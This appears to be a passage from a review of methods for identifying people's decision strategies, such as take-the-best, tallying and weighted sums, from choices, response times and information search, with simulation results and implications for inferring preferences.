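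### Classifying strategies from choices

Psychologists call decision algorithms like these strategies. Bröder and Schiffer proposed a widely used way of identifying a person's strategy in 2003, which Glöckner (2009), in *Investigating intuitive and deliberate processes statistically*, describes and extends. The researcher lists some candidate strategies, asks several types of question many times each, and calculates how probable the person's answers are under each strategy $k$:

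$$L_k \propto \prod_j (1-\varepsilon_k)^{m_{jk}}\; \varepsilon_k^{\,n_j - m_{jk}}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of questions of type $j$, $m_{jk}$ is the number of answers to them that match strategy $k$, and $\varepsilon_k$ is the slip rate, estimated as the share of all answers that don't match the strategy. Where someone using the strategy would have to guess, the researcher sets the slip rate to 0.5. The researcher then picks the strategy that makes the answers most probable. Later versions of the method also penalize extra parameters.

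*Methodological notes on model comparisons and strategy classification* (Moshagen and Hilbig, 2011) uses three types of question from Bröder and Schiffer's work. For example, a person might judge which of two cities is larger from four cues, such as whether each has an international airport. The cues are numbered from most to least reliable, and their reliabilities are the weights in the weighted sum.

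| Type | Cues favouring the first option | Cues favouring the second | Take-the-best | Tallying | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 3 | 4 | First | First | First |
| 2 | 1 | 2 and 3 | First | Second | Second |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | First | Guess | First |

Hilbig and Moshagen, in *Erratum to Generalized outcome-based strategy classification*, specify the slip rates that two of these strategies require. Take-the-best must have the same rate on all three types. Tallying must have the same rate on the first two and 50% on the third.

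This requirement catches errors that counting matching answers would miss. Suppose someone answers 30 questions of each type and picks the first option 30 times on type 1, 21 times on type 2 and 30 times on type 3. Take-the-best matches 81 of the 90 answers, which looks like a 10% slip rate, but all nine mismatches are on type 2. If the person slipped 10% of the time on every type, the chance of at least nine slips on type 2 and none on the other types would be about four in a million.

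Moshagen and Hilbig give a real example, the recognition heuristic, which is the rule that a city you have heard of is larger than one you haven't. It often matches more than 80% of people's answers. However, people tend to follow it when it gives the right answer and depart from it when it gives the wrong one, so they must be using other knowledge too.

A constant slip rate is a strong assumption, because people who weigh several cues may well make more mistakes when the options' totals are close. Hilbig and Moshagen's generalised method can also compare strategies whose choices are probabilistic, so it allows slip rates to differ between types of question.

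### Recovering known strategies

Researchers check these methods by simulating people with known strategies and counting how often the method identifies those strategies correctly. Moshagen and Hilbig simulated 1,000 people for each strategy, with 30 questions of each type and a slip rate of 10%. The method correctly identified all of the take-the-best users, 99.6% of the weighted-sum users and 97.9% of the tallying users.

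The method makes more mistakes when people slip more. Glöckner simulated people who answered 60 questions, ten each of six types, and slipped 25% of the time. The last column of the table gives the results when the method also used decision times and confidence ratings.

| Simulated strategy | Identified from choices | Identified from choices, times and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 93% | 96% |
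| Weighted sum | 88% | 96% |
| Tallying | 79% | 94% |
| Guessing | 61% | 83% |

The method misclassified 30% of the guessers as people who tally when it used only their choices. The two groups are easy to confuse because people who tally also have to guess on four of the six types.

These error rates apply only when the person's strategy is on the researcher's list. Moshagen and Hilbig also simulated people who looked through the cues in order and chose the first option to reach three positive cues. This strategy was not on the list, but the method assigned about 85% of these people to a listed one, split almost equally between take-the-best and the weighted sum. Those two strategies predict different choices only on type 2, where the simulated people were guessing, so which of the two a person was assigned to depended on chance. Yet the statistical evidence for the assigned strategy over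 the runner-up nearly always looked strong.

They address this by checking whether each strategy fits the answers at all before asking which one fits best. This correctly left 95.5% of the people with the unlisted strategy unclassified, but it also failed to classify between 6% and 10% of the people whose strategies were on the list.

The three questions that were enough in the example of the flats carry the same risk. Someone with weights of 3, 2 and 1.5 would agree with tallying on both opposed patterns, and with take-the-best on all six patterns where tallying guesses. After three opposed questions, the observer could favour tallying over take-the-best by 729 to 1, even though the person uses neither. The observer would need about 13 questions on which tallying guesses to distinguish this person from someone who tallies.

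Strategies are harder to identify from preferences than from judgements about cities, because the researcher can't know in advance how much each feature should count. In *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice*, Banavar and Bansak (2026) infer each person's strategy, weights and preferred features together from 30 choices. Their method identified nearly all simulated users of take-the-best and tallying without noise, 89% with 10% noise and 81% with 20% noise. At the same two noise levels, it identified 71.5% and 58.9% of simulated users of a weighted sum in which several features could affect the outcome.

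When simulated people used a weighted sum with very unequal weights, the method classified them as take-the-best users with high confidence. When the weights were equal, it classified them as tallying. Banavar and Bansak argue that the method should do this, since it finds the strategy that best describes the choices. That is reasonable for prediction, but it hides the trade-offs that reward inference needs. Glöckner similarly argues that because a weighted sum can produce the same choices as either shortcut, the shares of people reported to use these shortcuts in earlier studies are upper limits.

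### People who change strategy

In the cases so far, each person used one strategy throughout. Banavar and Bansak asked 1,964 Americans to make 30 choices on each of three topics: immigrants to admit, Senate candidates and climate policies. Take-the-best was the most common classification, but people's classifications varied across the topics for 66.6% of them when the two options differed on every feature, and for 76.2% when the options sometimes matched on one to three features.

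These figures probably overstate how often people change strategy. If the method is right 89% of the time and its errors are independent, about 30% of people who never change will get at least one wrong label over three topics, rising to about 63% if the method is right 71.5% of the time. People can also appear to switch strategy when only their weights differ between topics. Someone who always uses a weighted sum will look like a take-the-best user on climate policy if one feature, such as cost, matters far more to them than the rest.

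People may also switch strategies within a single task. *Testing adaptive toolbox models* (Scheibehenne, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers, 2013) compares a model in which a person always uses one strategy with a model in which they use each of two strategies some of the time. The second model can produce the same choices as the first, but it also allows many other patterns, so it gives less probability to the pattern that a single strategy produces.

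In simulations, 80 choices by someone who always used one strategy and made no errors favoured the simpler model over the mixture by 40 to 1. If the person used each strategy half the time, 80 choices favoured the mixture by more than a million to 1. When the simulated people made half of their choices at random, the ratios fell to 4 to 1 for the simpler model and 8 to 1 for the mixture. Doubling the choices to 160 raised the ratio for the mixture to 84 to 1.

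Scheibehenne and colleagues then reanalysed the last 48 choices by each of 40 people in an experiment where feedback rewarded either take-the-best or a weighted sum. For 16 of the 20 people rewarded for take-the-best, a mixture of the two strategies described their choices better than take-the-best alone. Of the 20 rewarded for a weighted sum, 14 seemed to use only the weighted sum.

A mixture model gives the share of choices a person made with each strategy, but not when they switched. In *Modeling Strategy Switches in Multi-attribute Decision Making*, Lee and Gluck (2021) infer when people switch and how likely they are to move from one strategy to another, and apply the method to data from five earlier experiments. Switching may also affect planning. *Toward the cognitive modeling of dynamic decision making* found a small group who seemed to plan ahead in simpler decision trees but not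 in fuller ones.

Knowing when someone switches decision algorithms would help reward inference. If a person weighs every feature when they have time and uses take-the-best when they are rushed, only their unhurried choices reveal trade-offs. An observer who treats all the choices alike may overestimate how much the person cares about the feature they check first when rushed.

### Learning from other people's choices

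When each person makes only a few choices, an observer can supplement them with other people's choices. The usual method is a hierarchical model, which assumes that each person's parameters come from a shared distribution and estimates that distribution from everyone's choices together.

Suppose other people use take-the-best for 70% of their choices on average, and they vary enough that this average should count for as much as ten choices by a new person. The new person makes five choices that distinguish the strategies, and only one fits take-the-best. Those choices alone suggest that the person uses take-the-best 20% of the time. Combined with the group average, and ignoring slips, they suggest $(7+1)/(10+5)$, or 53%. If the person instead makes 100 such choices and 20 fit take-the-best, the combined estimate is 25%, so the group average matters much less. Using the group average keeps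 the observer from reading too much into a few choices, but it also makes unusual people look more typical than they are.

With this kind of pooling, Scheibehenne and colleagues estimated that take-the-best accounted for 71% of choices in the group rewarded for using it and 10% in the other group. Averaging separate estimates for each person in the other group gave 15%. The pooled estimates describe the groups well enough to show a clear effect of the feedback.

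A pooled comparison of models can mislead an observer about individuals. In the group rewarded for a weighted sum, the pooled data favoured a mixture by more than a million to 1, although 14 of the 20 people appeared to use a single strategy. The other six were enough to rule out everyone using it. In a simulation with few slips, two exceptions among 20 people had the same effect. An assistant that applied the group result to each person would wrongly expect most of them to switch strategies.

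Pooling also cannot separate take-the-best from weights of 4, 2 and 1 if everyone answers questions with the same 27 patterns. Each person's choices leave the same ambiguity, so the shared distribution is ambiguous too.

### Choosing questions that discriminate

Choosing which questions to ask can often help an observer more than asking more of them. In the example of the flats, removing every pattern with a neutral cue leaves eight patterns, two of which are opposed. The observer then needs 10 or 11 random questions to reach 100 to 1, instead of 22. But if the rents always differ, a take-the-best user never considers the commute or the noise, so the observer cannot learn which of these comes second.

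Banavar and Bansak's results show a similar trade-off. Among simulated people who used a weighted sum with fairly balanced weights and made no slips, their method identified 93% when the options differed on every feature and 69% when some features matched. But matching features made real participants use more of the information, or at least appear to. The share classified as take-the-best users fell from 53.7% to 44.6%, and the share classified as using a weighted sum rose from 29.8% to 39.9%. Asking people to rate each option as well as choose between them also reduced take-the-best classifications. Changing the questions can therefore change the algorithm that the observer is trying to measure.

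Many questions in a typical set do little to distinguish any given pair of strategies. In Glöckner's simulation, take-the-best and the weighted sum disagreed on only one of the six question types, so only ten of the 60 choices directly favoured one over the other. Even if the person slipped on 25% of choices, ten such choices would give average odds of about 240 to 1 for the strategy they were using, provided the slip rate was known. Replacing some of the other questions with more of this type would strengthen that comparison, but the observer would learn less about whether the person was tallying or using a strategy not on the list.

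### Response times, eye movements and searches

Two algorithms that always lead to the same choice may take different amounts of time. Someone using take-the-best should answer faster when the first cue decides the choice than when they need the second, while someone who carefully adds up every cue should take about the same time on every question. Glöckner's extended method therefore combines the probability of a person's choices with the probability of their decision times and confidence ratings under each strategy. This improved identification for all four strategies, as the table of simulated strategies shows.

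Response times and confidence ratings also made it possible to separate two models that predicted exactly the same choices. In one, people deliberately compute a weighted sum of the cues. In the other, they intuitively form an overall impression in which all the cues influence each other at once, so conflicting cues slow them down. In simulations with 60 questions, the method separated the two acceptably when the average times and confidence ratings for the most extreme types of question differed by at least one standard deviation. With smaller differences, it tended to mistake intuitive choosers for deliberate ones. Doubling the number of questions helped, but not enough when the difference was only half a standard deviation. The simulated times followed the models exactly apart from random noise, whereas real times also depend on practice and distraction.

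Banavar and Bansak checked their classifications against response times, which their method had not used. People classified as using a weighted sum took longest, followed in order by those classified as tallying, those using take-the-best, and those guessing. When some features matched, only the take-the-best group took clearly longer. This fits take-the-best, in which people move on to another feature only when the most important one doesn't decide the choice.

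The result supports the classifications for the group but does not show which strategy any one person used. Another possible explanation is that people take longer over close decisions. Someone with very unequal weights would then answer quickly when the options differed on the feature that person weights most, and slowly when the options matched on it. Banavar and Bansak argue that response times in a group with many such people should have two peaks, and they found no clear sign of two peaks. Their argument assumes that adding up the features takes noticeably longer even when one of them dominates.

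Response times may also reveal whether someone alternates between two strategies. *Specificity and sensitivity of the fixed-point test for binary mixture distributions* examines a test based on a simple property of mixtures. Suppose the probability densities of response times under the two strategies are $f(t)$ and $g(t)$, and the person uses the first for a share $p$ of their choices. The overall density is

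$$p\,f(t) + (1-p)\,g(t)$$

At any time $t$ where $f(t) = g(t)$, this total is the same whatever the value of $p$. So if a person changes how often they use each strategy from one condition to another, the curves for all conditions should cross at the same point. The test needs conditions that change the mixture without changing how long either strategy takes.

Researchers can observe the search for information more directly with information boards, the displays of hidden facts mentioned earlier. A take-the-best user should compare all the options on the most important cue first and stop if that cue separates them. Someone who tallies should uncover every fact about one option before moving to the next. *Identifying decision strategies* (Riedl, Brandstätter and Roithmayr, 2008) combines these records with people's choices to distinguish 13 strategies, far more than the choice-based studies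 above.

Glöckner warns that information boards, which make people uncover facts one at a time, can change how people decide. They make it harder to compare options quickly or form an overall impression, so people may turn to a step-by-step strategy they would not otherwise use. Eye tracking interferes less because all the facts stay visible. But someone can look at a fact without using it, so neither method directly shows how a person combines what they have seen.

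A record that someone stopped after comparing the rents would rule out the weighted sum with weights of 4, 2 and 1 as a description of how they decided. But it would not show how much extra rent a shorter commute is worth to them, because they chose without considering the commute.
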